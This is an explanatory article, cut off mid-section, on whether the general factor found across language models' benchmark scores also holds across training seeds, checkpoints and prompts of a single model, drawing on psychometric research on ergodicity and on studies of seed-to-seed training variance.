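# Training seeds and checkpoints as populations for studying the structure of AI abilities

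## What is being compared: models, training runs, checkpoints and prompts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which store what it has learned. Researchers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model that scores well on one benchmark, such as mathematics, usually scores well on others, such as reading. Charles Spearman described the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904. Researchers who apply factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, to language models usually find one strong general factor.

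That result concerns differences between models. How abilities are related within any one model is a separate question. Suppose a laboratory trains the same network on the same text ten times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies' scores will differ, and a copy that is stronger in mathematics may or may not also be stronger in reading. The correlation between different companies' models is not enough to tell which, because those models also differ in size, data and much else.

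A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure. The training seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same procedure may differ only in their seed. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run. A prompt variant is a different way of putting the same question to the same finished weights, such as with new wording or another answer format.

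### From a table of scores to a general factor

The scores in this table are made up. The top four rows represent four different models, and the bottom four represent four training runs of Model C's recipe, each with a different seed.

| Case | Mathematics | Reading | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Model B | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Model C | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Model D | 80 | 90 | 70 |
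| Recipe C, seed 1 | 57 | 61 | 39 |
| Recipe C, seed 2 | 59 | 59 | 43 |
| Recipe C, seed 3 | 61 | 59 | 37 |
| Recipe C, seed 4 | 63 | 61 | 41 |

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The correlation between mathematics and reading across the four models is calculated from each model's distance from the average on both tests. Model A, for example, is 30 points below average in mathematics and 25 below in reading. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding up the products gives 1,400. Squaring the distances and adding them up separately for each test gives 2,000 and 1,300. The correlation is 1,400 / √(2,000 × 1,300), or 0.87. Mathematics and coding correlate at 0.89, and reading and coding at 0.92. A correlation matrix is the square table that holds all of these numbers.

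A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from such a matrix, and a loading measures how strongly a test depends on it. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), gives the basic model as x = Lf + e, where x is a case's test scores, f its factor scores, L the loadings and e an error for each test. With one factor, and with every test on a common scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.92 for mathematics, 0.95 for reading and 0.98 for coding reproduce the correlations across the four models (0.92 × 0.95 gives the 0.87 above). Three tests are too few to check the one-factor model, because one factor can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations. Ten tests give 45 correlations, which one factor can fail to reproduce.

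Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. The squares average 0.90 here, which is what phrases such as "one factor explains 90% of the variance" refer to. A factor is called a general factor when all or nearly all tests load positively on it.

In the lower half of the table, all three correlations across the four seeds are exactly zero, so there is no factor to find, even though the tests are the same and the seeds use Model C's recipe. Other imaginary numbers could have shown the seeds behaving just like the models. The example shows only that the upper rows do not constrain the lower ones.

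Some studies use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, including noise specific to each test, so its percentages are a little higher. For the four models in the table, the first principal component captures 93% of the variance, while the factor captures 90%.

### What researchers have found across models

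*AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme, rival statistical models. In one, every benchmark has its own factor and the factors are uncorrelated, which the paper calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. In the other, a single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share. Most published results are much closer to the single-factor model, though the earliest leaned towards something in between.

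In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that balances goodness of fit against simplicity selected three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. With almost as many tasks as models, the estimates were bound to be unreliable, and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where social scientists usually require at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave three similar groups. The factors also correlated with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so the result is compatible with a general factor underlying all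 three.

The general factor was more prominent in a larger sample, studied by Ilić and Gignac (2024) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so the researchers clustered the scores, compared names and kept 591. All correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The results also show how reading and mathematics are related across models. Scores on a European history test that demands close reading correlated at 0.80 with a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions, 0.68 with grade-school word problems and 0.51 with elementary mathematics items.

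Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities modelled on human ones, under a general factor, but that model did not give an interpretable solution. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading did fit, once they let three pairs of very similar tests correlate independently of the factors. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in human samples. Nine of the twelve tests came from a single collection, MMLU, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow battery may have inflated the figure.

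The models and tests in these two studies are now dated, but 2026 work with newer models and harder benchmarks still finds a general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks with data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than factors from random data of the same size, retained one factor, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under a one-factor model, those two tests should correlate at about 0.72. The battery also included tests of long-context reasoning, instruction following and work in a computer terminal,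 so the factor looks less likely to be only exam knowledge than it did in 2024.

The same researchers gave ten models picture puzzles of the Raven type, in which the solver completes a pattern, and scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a general factor may be general only over the tests researchers chose. The choice of tests also matters in *AGC-Bench* (2026), where one factor explains 81.5% of the variance among 83 models on six domains of creativity and persists after the researchers subtract what performance on letter-string analogies predicts. That is a larger share than Haznitrama and colleagues found, but tests of creativity resemble one another, and the two factors may not be the same variable. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the leading factor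 explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components explain more variance than they would in random data, and the researchers keep all three.

Results depend on when the models were released as well as on the tests used. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and ran principal component analysis on them by period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to real divergence, as laboratories moved from one shared recipe (larger models, more data) to specialised designs and long chains of reasoning.

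The last of those figures is very weak evidence. It comes from four models on four tests, too few for a significance check, as Krakauer says, and no second component is significant in any analysis that allows one. The drop from 92% to 77% on a battery of five benchmarks is better supported, though each percentage comes from seven models. Saturation could also explain the drop. By 2024 strong models were scoring close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, and when scores bunch up near a test's ceiling, its correlations with other tests can fall regardless of any change in the underlying abilities. Krakauer describes this saturation but does not separate its effect from that of specialisation.

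### Why such a factor may describe the sample

A between-model design compares different models, usually with one trained copy of each. These models differ in many ways at once. The 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' sample had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion weights and were released from 2020 to 2023. Eight had gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Any of these differences can raise many scores together and so produce a general factor that doesn't show how a single network organises its abilities.

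Model size is the most likely explanation for the "general ability". Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families, a family being one recipe that a developer trained at several sizes. They excluded instruction-tuned models to keep the others comparable. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which accounted for more than 90% of the component's variation. Within a family, then, the "general ability" is nearly a measure of training compute. Kearns argues more generally that the dominant factor in such analyses is a proxy for scale, and shows that it disappears from a large set of leaderboard results under a model that explicitly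 lets size affect abilities.

Size explains only part of the differences across model families. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which leaves roughly 70% of the variation in factor scores unexplained. Release date is another possible explanation, since later models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance across 19 models fell from 90% to 77%. What remains could be a property that language models share by nature. It could also come from the data recipe (the pretraining text and how a developer filters and mixes it), the laboratory's skill and budget, or post-training (everything a developer does to a model after its main training on text). Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning correlated with higher scores on their reasoning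 factor (0.44) and lower scores on language modelling (−0.50), so post-training shifts the profile of abilities as well as the level.

Statistical adjustment can remove these differences one at a time, but only those that developers disclose, and many do not publish their data recipe or even the size of their models. The models also may not form a population in the statistical sense. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes too quickly for stable estimates. Krakauer adds that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that laboratories train with well-known benchmarks in mind. A psychologist who samples adults from a town has these problems in much milder form, if at all.

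### Four populations, from the loosest to the tightest

Test scores can vary across different models. They can also vary across training runs, checkpoints or prompts, and comparing these holds more fixed than comparing models does. We can call each of these four sources of variation a level.

| Level | What all cases share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | The tests | Size, design, data recipe, amount of training, post-training, date, seed |
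| Seeds of one recipe | Size, design, data recipe, amount of training, post-training | Starting weights and order of the data |
| Checkpoints of one run | All of that, and the seed | How much of the training is complete |
| Prompts to one set of weights | Every weight | Wording, examples and format of the question |

Comparing training runs that differ only in their seed removes the differences that the studies above tried to subtract. Two such runs have the same size and the same data, and neither comes from a richer laboratory. They are also close to the independent draws from one well-defined process that the statistics assume, provided that whoever trained them publishes every run and not only the good ones. But seeds leave less variation to explain. The imaginary models above span 60 points in mathematics and the imaginary seeds span six. If real seeds also score close together, test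 noise will hide more of whatever pattern they have. Studies that compare different models can't show how seeds differ, because when each recipe appears only once, a lucky seed and a better recipe look the same.

Checkpoints from one run share even the seed, but they come in order. Krakauer's complaint that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything should apply even more strongly to checkpoints. Nearly every ability improves over a run, so strong positive correlations across its checkpoints are close to guaranteed and mean little until an analyst removes the common trend. The table is therefore ordered by what stays fixed, and the size of the differences need not follow that order. For example, the first and last checkpoints of one run can differ much more than two finished models from rival companies.

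Giving different prompts to one set of weights is a within-model design, in which the cases are repeated measurements of a single fixed network. The scores still vary. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed performance considerably. If the wordings that lower a model's mathematics scores also lower its reading scores, differences between models cannot have caused the correlation. The weakness of this design is that there is no natural population of prompts to sample, only the variants that a researcher thought of writing. A badly worded instruction could also lower scores on every test at once and so produce a general factor by itself.

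No published study appears to have given the same battery of tests to all four populations. Researchers have measured them separately, on different networks and with different tests, and factor analysts have studied differences between models far more than the others. Claims that the structure in one population matches the structure in another are currently either derived from assumptions or proposed as something to test.

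## Why a factor found between models may not exist within one

Each model in a table of benchmark scores is a single training run with one seed, saved at one point in training and tested with one set of prompts. The seed, the checkpoint and the prompts can each change its scores. The correlations in the table therefore mix patterns from several levels, and a strong pattern at one level can hide a weak or opposite one at another.

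### One covariance matrix per level

We can write one network's score on one task as a sum:

score = task average + model effect + seed effect + checkpoint effect + prompt effect + error

The model effect is the difference between a recipe's typical score and the average over all recipes. The seed effect is how far a particular run lands above or below its recipe's typical score. The checkpoint and prompt effects are the further shifts that come from when in training the network was saved and how the questions were asked. Error is whatever remains, such as randomness in how a model picks its words. Each effect has its own value for each task, so one seed may add two points in mathematics and subtract one in reading.

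The covariance of two tasks is the average product of their distances from the mean, before the scaling that turns it into a correlation. If we multiply the sum for mathematics by the sum for reading, we get the product of the two model effects, the product of the two seed effects and so on, plus mixed products such as the model effect on mathematics times the seed effect on reading. If the effects at different levels are independent, the mixed products average out to zero. One covariance per level remains. The same is true of every pair of tasks, so whole matrices add up:

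total covariance = models + seeds + checkpoints + prompts + error

Psychologists use the same kind of sum for people. *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures* (Voelkle, Brose and colleagues, 2014) splits the variance among people on any one day into a part from stable differences between them and a part from their temporary states. The algebra doesn't require the matrices at different levels to resemble each other.

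In an invented example with three tasks, each task has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 10 points across models, and every pair of tasks correlates at 0.8. Across seeds of any one recipe, the standard deviation is 2 points and every pair correlates at −0.5. The example leaves out the other levels. The covariance of two tasks is their correlation times their two standard deviations, so it is 80 across models and −2 across seeds.

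| Source of variation | Variance of each task | Covariance of two tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Seeds | 4 | −2 | −0.50 |
| Sample with one run per model | 104 | 78 | 0.75 |

A researcher with one run of each model sees only the bottom row, where the correlation is (80 − 2) / 104 = 0.75. This is an average of the model-level correlation (0.8) and the seed-level correlation (−0.5), weighted by each level's share of the variance, about 96% and 4%. If the seed-level correlation were 1, the observed correlation would rise only to 0.81. In a sample of 50 models, the standard error of a correlation this size is about 0.06, as large as that difference.

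Factor analysis of the mixed sample would find a strong general factor with a loading of 0.87 on each task. Across seeds there is no general factor. The three correlations of −0.5 mean that the seed effects on the three tasks always add up to zero, so a run that gains two points in mathematics loses a total of two in reading and coding. A single factor can't produce three negative correlations. If reading and coding both load with the opposite sign to mathematics, they load with the same sign as each other and should correlate positively. The example is deliberately extreme, since −0.5 is the lowest correlation that three tasks can all share.

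With several runs of each recipe, the researcher could subtract the recipe's average from each run and correlate what is left. Test noise is a bigger problem for this correlation than for the one in the mixed sample. If we add independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score, the correlation in the mixed sample falls from 0.75 to 0.72, while the correlation across seeds weakens from −0.5 to −0.25.

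The sum depends on the assumptions that effects at different levels are independent and don't interact. They would interact if, for instance, seeds mattered more for some recipes than for others. The total would still split into a between-recipe part and a within-recipe part, but the within-recipe part would be an average that may not describe any recipe. If two tasks correlate at 0.5 across the seeds of half the recipes and at −0.5 across the seeds of the rest, and the spread is the same everywhere, the average within-recipe correlation is zero. Percentage scores nearly guarantee some interaction, because a seed can't add five points to a recipe that already scores 98%.

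Researchers usually give every model the same prompt. If model and prompt effects simply add, the prompt shifts every model's score by the same amount and doesn't change the covariance between tasks. But if model and prompt interact, so that the format suits some models better than others, that advantage affects the covariance as a difference in ability would.

Model effects and seed effects are not independent when developers choose which run to release. A laboratory with a large budget may use a better training recipe and also pick the best of more runs. Its published model then has both a high model effect and a high seed effect, so the products of the two effects no longer average to zero.

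### When one level can stand in for another

Nearly all the evidence for a general factor in human intelligence comes from correlating scores across many people. This evidence doesn't show whether one person's abilities rise and fall together from day to day. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries a few rules and sees that each number is the sum of the previous two. General intelligence can explain why he scores higher than someone else, but it isn't one of the steps he goes through. Researchers infer general intelligence from differences between people, and a model of those differences doesn't describe how any one person produces an answer.

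Height is different, as they point out. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller person, so a change within him has the same effect as a difference between him and someone else. Training compute is a little like height. A developer can use more of it with the same training recipe, and within the families that Ruan and colleagues studied, the leading component of the scores rose with compute. But training with more compute produces a different network, and the rise doesn't show whether reading and mathematics move together across copies trained with the same amount.

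Borsboom and colleagues also describe simulations in which one person followed a one-factor model, another a two-factor model, and so on. When the simulators analysed everyone at a single point in time, a model with only one or two factors fitted very well, even if most individuals had some other structure. A good fit across cases is therefore weak evidence about the structure of any one case.

They distinguish three possibilities. A construct is locally homogeneous if the same factors describe differences between people and changes within each person, which they think is plausible for moods. It is locally heterogeneous if different people have different structures. It is locally irrelevant if it is so stable within a person that repeated scores vary only by error, leaving nothing for a factor to explain. They conclude that such a factor can cause differences between people without being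 a cause within anyone. Weinberger disputes this, arguing that a latent variable must be a cause within the subject if it is a cause at all. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) is a comment on his argument. On either view, a between-person analysis can't establish a within-person cause. Doing that requires measuring individuals repeatedly.

Ergodicity is the condition under which those repeated measurements would give the same answer as the comparison between people. The idea comes from physics, and the psychologist Peter Molenaar brought it into his field. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, sets out the two analyses side by side. One fixes the tasks and the occasion and pools across people. The other fixes the tasks and the person and pools across time. For normally distributed scores, the two have the same structure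 if the process meets two criteria:

- It is stationary. Means stay constant, there are no cycles, and the dependence between two occasions varies only with the time between them.
- It is homogeneous. Every person follows exactly the same model, with the same number of factors, loadings and error variances.

Practice and growth violate the first criterion. Suppose a person's scores on two tasks both climb steadily from 40 to 60 over 100 daily sessions, with unrelated daily fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 3 points. The shared trend gives each task's scores a variance of about 33, and the fluctuations add 9. The correlation over the 100 sessions is therefore 33/42, or 0.79, even though a good day on one task has no connection with a good day on the other. A general factor extracted from these scores would reflect time spent practising.

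To test the effect of a trend, Voelkle and colleagues simulated 100 people on 80 occasions, with the same one-factor model for everyone, and compared each person's structure over time with the structure across people on each occasion. Without a trend, the two differed significantly at the 1% level in 0.4% of the 8,000 comparisons. They then added a steady rise that reached about four standard deviations of the factor by the end, and the share with a significant difference rose to 90%. Removing the trend brought it down to 0.93%, about what chance would produce. The test compared means as well as covariances, so some of the differences found with the trend reflect only the shift in level.

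Homogeneity can fail even if everyone responds the same way. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives an invented example in which each person feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious on average. The relation between people has the opposite sign from the relation within each person because people differ in their long-run averages. The same can happen with language models, whose average scores differ by tens of points.

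Molenaar concludes that without ergodicity there is no lawful relation between the structure found between individuals and the structure within them. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reported variance two to four times larger within individuals than within groups, and also argued that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is stronger than it needs to be, because a process could fail it in a way that doesn't affect the question being studied. For example, people's averages may differ but vary together in the same pattern as their daily fluctuations, so the correlations carry over even though the means don't. Voelkle and colleagues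 take a similar position. They propose testing whether the two structures are equivalent after removing influences that belong to only one level, such as trends over time or differences between groups, and call this conditional equivalence.

For neural networks, the criteria separate the populations quite sharply. A finished network has fixed weights, so it can't improve with practice if each question starts a fresh conversation. Prompt variants therefore avoid the problem of growth, which is worst for checkpoints. Seeds have no order in time, so the relevant questions are whether every recipe's seeds share one covariance matrix and whether that matrix resembles the one across models.

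### Measuring how far two structures differ

Researchers can compare a correlation matrix across models with one across seeds in several ways, but each can miss a difference that matters.

The congruence coefficient compares two columns of loadings, one from each matrix. Multiply the two loadings for each task, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

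congruence = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

The congruence coefficient is 1 when the columns of loadings are proportional, so it ignores how strong the factor is. Loadings of 0.9 on three tasks across models and 0.3 on the same tasks across seeds have a congruence of 1, although the factor accounts for 81% of the variance across models and 9% across seeds. The coefficient also tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 compared with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.71, although the tasks are in the opposite order. When there is more than one factor, the loadings also have no fixed orientation. Molenaar treats two factor solutions as equivalent if a rotation can turn one into the other, so a researcher has to rotate before comparing them, and rotating one solution towards the other tends to make them look more alike.

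A test of equal loadings checks whether the data rule out a shared structure. The researcher fits a factor model to both populations twice, once forcing the loadings to be equal and once letting them differ. If the loadings really are equal, twice the difference in log-likelihood (a measure of how probable the data are under each version) follows a chi-squared distribution, so a large value is evidence against equality. Voelkle and colleagues used a strict version that forced every parameter to be equal, including the factor's variance. When comparing seeds with models, that version would fail just because seeds differ less than models do, so the factor variance should be free.

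The test will reject equality over trivial differences when there are thousands of cases, but it will seldom do so with ten seeds, because a measured correlation of zero across ten seeds is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. Equal loadings also don't imply equal causes. Voelkle and colleagues note that different causes between and within people could produce the same structure.

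Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole correlation matrices without any factor model. It measures how much information we lose by describing data from one distribution as if it came from another. For two correlation matrices A and B of K tasks, and normally distributed scores, a symmetric version is

divergence = trace(AB⁻¹) + trace(BA⁻¹) − 2K

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and B⁻¹ is the inverse of B. (Textbooks often halve this.) If the matrices are identical, each trace equals K and the divergence is zero. For two tasks in the worked example, the observed correlation of 0.75 is 0.05 away from the model-level correlation of 0.8 and 5.95 away from the seed-level correlation of −0.5.

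The divergence is a single number, so it doesn't show which tasks differ or in which direction. Differences among nearly identical tasks can dominate it, because correlations of 0.95 and 0.99 are 3.2 apart, while correlations of 0 and 0.5 are only 0.67 apart. The formula also needs more cases than tasks. With ten seeds and twelve tasks, the correlation matrix has no inverse and the divergence is undefined. And because correlation matrices discard the variances, the divergence can't show that one population varies far less than the other.

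### The COGITO study

Schmiedek and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*, made this comparison in people, with data from a project called COGITO. The participants were 101 adults aged 20 to 31, two thirds of them university students. On average, they completed 101 practice sessions in a laboratory over about 197 days, for a payment of between 1,450 and 1,950 euros. The analysis covers nine tasks, three for each of three abilities:

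- Perceptual speed: deciding quickly whether two strings of digits, two strings of letters or two objects are the same.
- Episodic memory: recalling lists of words, numbers paired with nouns, and the positions of objects on a grid.
- Working memory: keeping track of letters, of changing numbers, or of where a dot appeared three steps earlier.

The researchers set the presentation times of the memory tasks for each person, so that nobody scored near the floor or the ceiling. Two people might then have taken tests of different difficulty, which could have spoiled the comparison. But everyone had done all the tasks at all the presentation times before and after the daily sessions. So for each participant, the researchers could compute a between-person correlation matrix from the whole sample at that participant's own presentation times, and compare it with the participant's matrix over the daily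 sessions. They also repeated the analysis after removing slow trends from each person's scores, mainly to take out the effect of practice.

The average divergence between a person's own matrix and the matching between-person matrix was 5.90. If the daily scores had come from the between-person structure, sampling error alone would have produced a divergence of about 0.85. Even for the person closest to that structure, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.93 to 4.03. People's matrices also differed from one another, by 6.84 on average. Removing the trends cut this to 3.01, but the average divergence from the between-person structure only fell to 5.67. So practice seems to explain much of why people's structures differed from one another, but very little of why they differed from the group's.

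To interpret the 5.90, Schmiedek and colleagues compared it with the divergence produced by two artificial changes to the between-person matrix. Setting all correlations between different abilities to zero, which removes the general factor, produced a divergence of 0.80. Merging the three abilities into one produced a divergence of 11.36. They describe 5.90 as lying right between two theoretically important differences. But 0.80 is slightly less than the 0.85 expected from sampling error, so in this battery the divergence is barely sensitive to whether a general factor exists. The 5.90 is good evidence that the structures differ, but evidence about the general factor has to come from elsewhere.

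Some of the evidence comes from the first eigenvector, the nine task weights that make up the first principal component. The researchers scaled it to a length of one and added up the weights, a sum that reaches its maximum of 3 when all nine are equal. The average sum was 2.93 between persons, 2.08 within persons, and 1.06 within persons after removing trends. Dividing by 3 gives congruence coefficients of 0.98, 0.69 and 0.35 with a perfectly even general factor. After removing trends, the strongest pattern of daily variation within a typical person was therefore far from a factor that raises every task equally. These coefficients measure how even the pattern is, but not how strong it is.

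Schmiedek and colleagues also averaged the matrices over people and fitted a model with three abilities under one general factor. The abilities loaded on the general factor as follows.

| Ability | Between persons | Within persons, raw | Within persons, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

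These averages don't show a weaker general factor in the raw daily scores. Perceptual speed loads twice as highly on it within people as between them, probably because people improved at everything with practice. After the trends are removed, speed is unrelated to the general factor, and the working memory tasks have little in common, with loadings of 0.16 to 0.44 on their own ability. The evidence that the general factor is much less prominent within people is strongest in the individual matrices and in the data without trends.

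Prediction is perhaps the most practical test. The researchers ran about 90,000 regressions to predict a person's score on one task on one day from that person's scores on the other eight tasks the same day. Weights from the person's own matrix worked best. The between-person matrix reflects the tendency of people who are good at one task to be good at others. For almost all tasks, weights from that matrix predicted the trend-free daily scores no better than guessing the person's average.

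Schmiedek and colleagues suggest several reasons. Genes differ between people but not within a person, much as training data differs between recipes but not between seeds of one recipe. People may also concentrate on one task at the expense of another, and switch which one they favor from day to day. That would produce negative correlations across days, even while months of practice at both tasks produced a positive correlation between people, as in the worked example above. The study can't confirm this because the researchers didn't measure effort or mood for each task.

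The design has other limits. Nine tasks cover three abilities, and the sample was young. Repetition also changed what the tasks measured. The correlation between the speed tasks and a paper test of the same ability fell from 0.58 before the sessions to 0.28 after them, and the between-person matrix shifted by 4.15. Using the later matrix as the standard made the distances larger (9.77 for raw scores and 14.08 without trends), so the shift probably doesn't explain the main result. Daily scores also contain measurement error, which lowers the correlations of people with noisier scores even if their underlying structure is the same. An earlier analysis by the same group found reliable differences between days on all nine tasks, but the comparison of matrices doesn't correct for the error that remains. Successive days also resemble each other, so 101 sessions provide less information than 101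 independent observations. The 0.85 expected by chance is therefore probably too low, though hardly by enough to account for 5.90.

Voelkle and colleagues had run a more hopeful test on the same participants, using their daily ratings of how attentive, interested and alert they felt. Of 10,100 comparisons between one person's structure and the structure across people on one occasion, only two showed no significant difference. After each person's average was subtracted, 31% showed no significant difference. Allowing each day's attentiveness to depend on the day before raised this to 42%, and analysing men and women separately raised it to about 54%. Some of that last gain may be an artefact, because splitting the sample halves the number of people in each comparison, which makes real differences harder to detect. Voelkle and colleagues call the result a glass half full or half empty. Even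 after these corrections, the structure across people was a poor guide to many of the individuals.

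## What a training seed changes, and which multi-seed models are public

Schmiedek and colleagues needed about a hundred sessions from each participant to see how one person's abilities vary together. For a training recipe, the corresponding data come from repeated runs. Each run takes as much compute as the first, so few groups have trained enough copies of one language model to study how the copies vary. What researchers can learn from the copies also depends on which parts of training the seed controls.

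### What is random in a training run

Before training starts, a program draws every weight at random. For BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words, it draws them from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, cutting off extreme values. Networks with different draws are all useless at this point, but they begin training with different weights.

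The program then feeds in the training text in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. The seed fixes the order, which matters because each adjustment depends on the weights left by earlier batches. In some software the seed also changes what each sequence contains. The code for *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a new seed joins different documents together.

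Some training recipes add more randomness. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. BERT uses dropout and also hides words at random. Developers of image classifiers often use data augmentation, training on randomly flipped, shifted or partly covered copies of each picture. Many recent language models use none of these methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models in which only the starting weights and data order were random.

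Hardware can make training runs differ even when the seed is fixed. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, and their order can change from one run to the next. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Kim and colleagues ran most of their jobs in a mode that reproduces results bit for bit.

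Such tiny differences can grow. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The two networks in each pair had the same seed, but Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001 before training. After 128 epochs (passes through the training data), they disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In shorter training runs the gap was wider, with 7.0 to 7.5% disagreement for the altered weight and about 8.5% for different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of just the first step had a similar effect, so uncontrolled rounding could probably produce nearly as much variation as a new seed in a long training run. Jordan didn't test that directly, because the code was deterministic once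 all the seeds were fixed.

The number of chips can also matter, because it may change which chip receives which data. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, discussed below, compares runs on two and four chips, but the runs also use different seeds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of chips.

### Varying one source or all of them

After enough training, varying one source of randomness can produce about as much variation between runs as varying several. Jordan gave the starting weights, data order and data augmentation separate seeds, then varied either all three or only one, training 4,000 networks under each condition. After one epoch, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when all three seeds varied, and the variance was 25 to 40% lower when only one did. After 64 epochs, the difference had disappeared. The standard deviation was 0.160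 points when all three varied and 0.158 points when only the starting weights did, a gap small enough to be chance.

If the three sources contributed equally and independently, their variances would add, and each source alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.160 / √3, or 0.092. The observed 0.158 rules this out for long trainings.

This result also limits what we can mean by a lucky seed. The variance across all runs is the sum of two parts:

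total variance = average variance among runs that share a data order + variance between the averages of different data orders

If the first part is already as large as the total, the second must be close to zero. No data order is then much better than another when we average over starting weights, and the same reasoning applies to the starting weights. A run that does well owes its score to the combination, so reusing its data order with new starting weights would not preserve the advantage. (This assumes that the data order Jordan held fixed was a typical one.)

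Earlier studies disagreed about which source of variation matters most. Jordan cites some in which the starting weights had more effect than the data order and one that found the opposite. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since it changed which source mattered most in Jordan's own experiments.

Kim and colleagues made the same comparison for a language model with 300 million weights. They trained it on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated 16 times, and measured the loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. The loss was about 3.6, according to the curve they fitted across model sizes. They trained five models for each condition.

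| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

The pattern matches Jordan's, but five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval around 0.0076 is about 0.005 to 0.022, which includes the 0.0058 expected if the two sources contributed equally and independently. Stronger support comes from averaging the predictions of several copies, which helps only when the copies make different mistakes. Averaging copies that differed in just one of the two ways gave most of the improvement gained by averaging copies that differed in both.

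Jordan's results for long trainings are probably more relevant to language models than the results for short ones, even though most language models pass through their data only about once. The number of weight updates is probably a better measure of length than the number of passes. Jordan's 64 epochs amount to 6,400 updates, while the Pythia models described below each had 143,000.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

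Pretraining is the long training on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter training on a specific task that starts from the pretrained weights. BERT, for example, needs fine-tuning before it can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A researcher adds a small output layer and trains the network on labelled examples. Fine-tuning has its own seed, which sets the new layer's random starting weights and the order of the examples.

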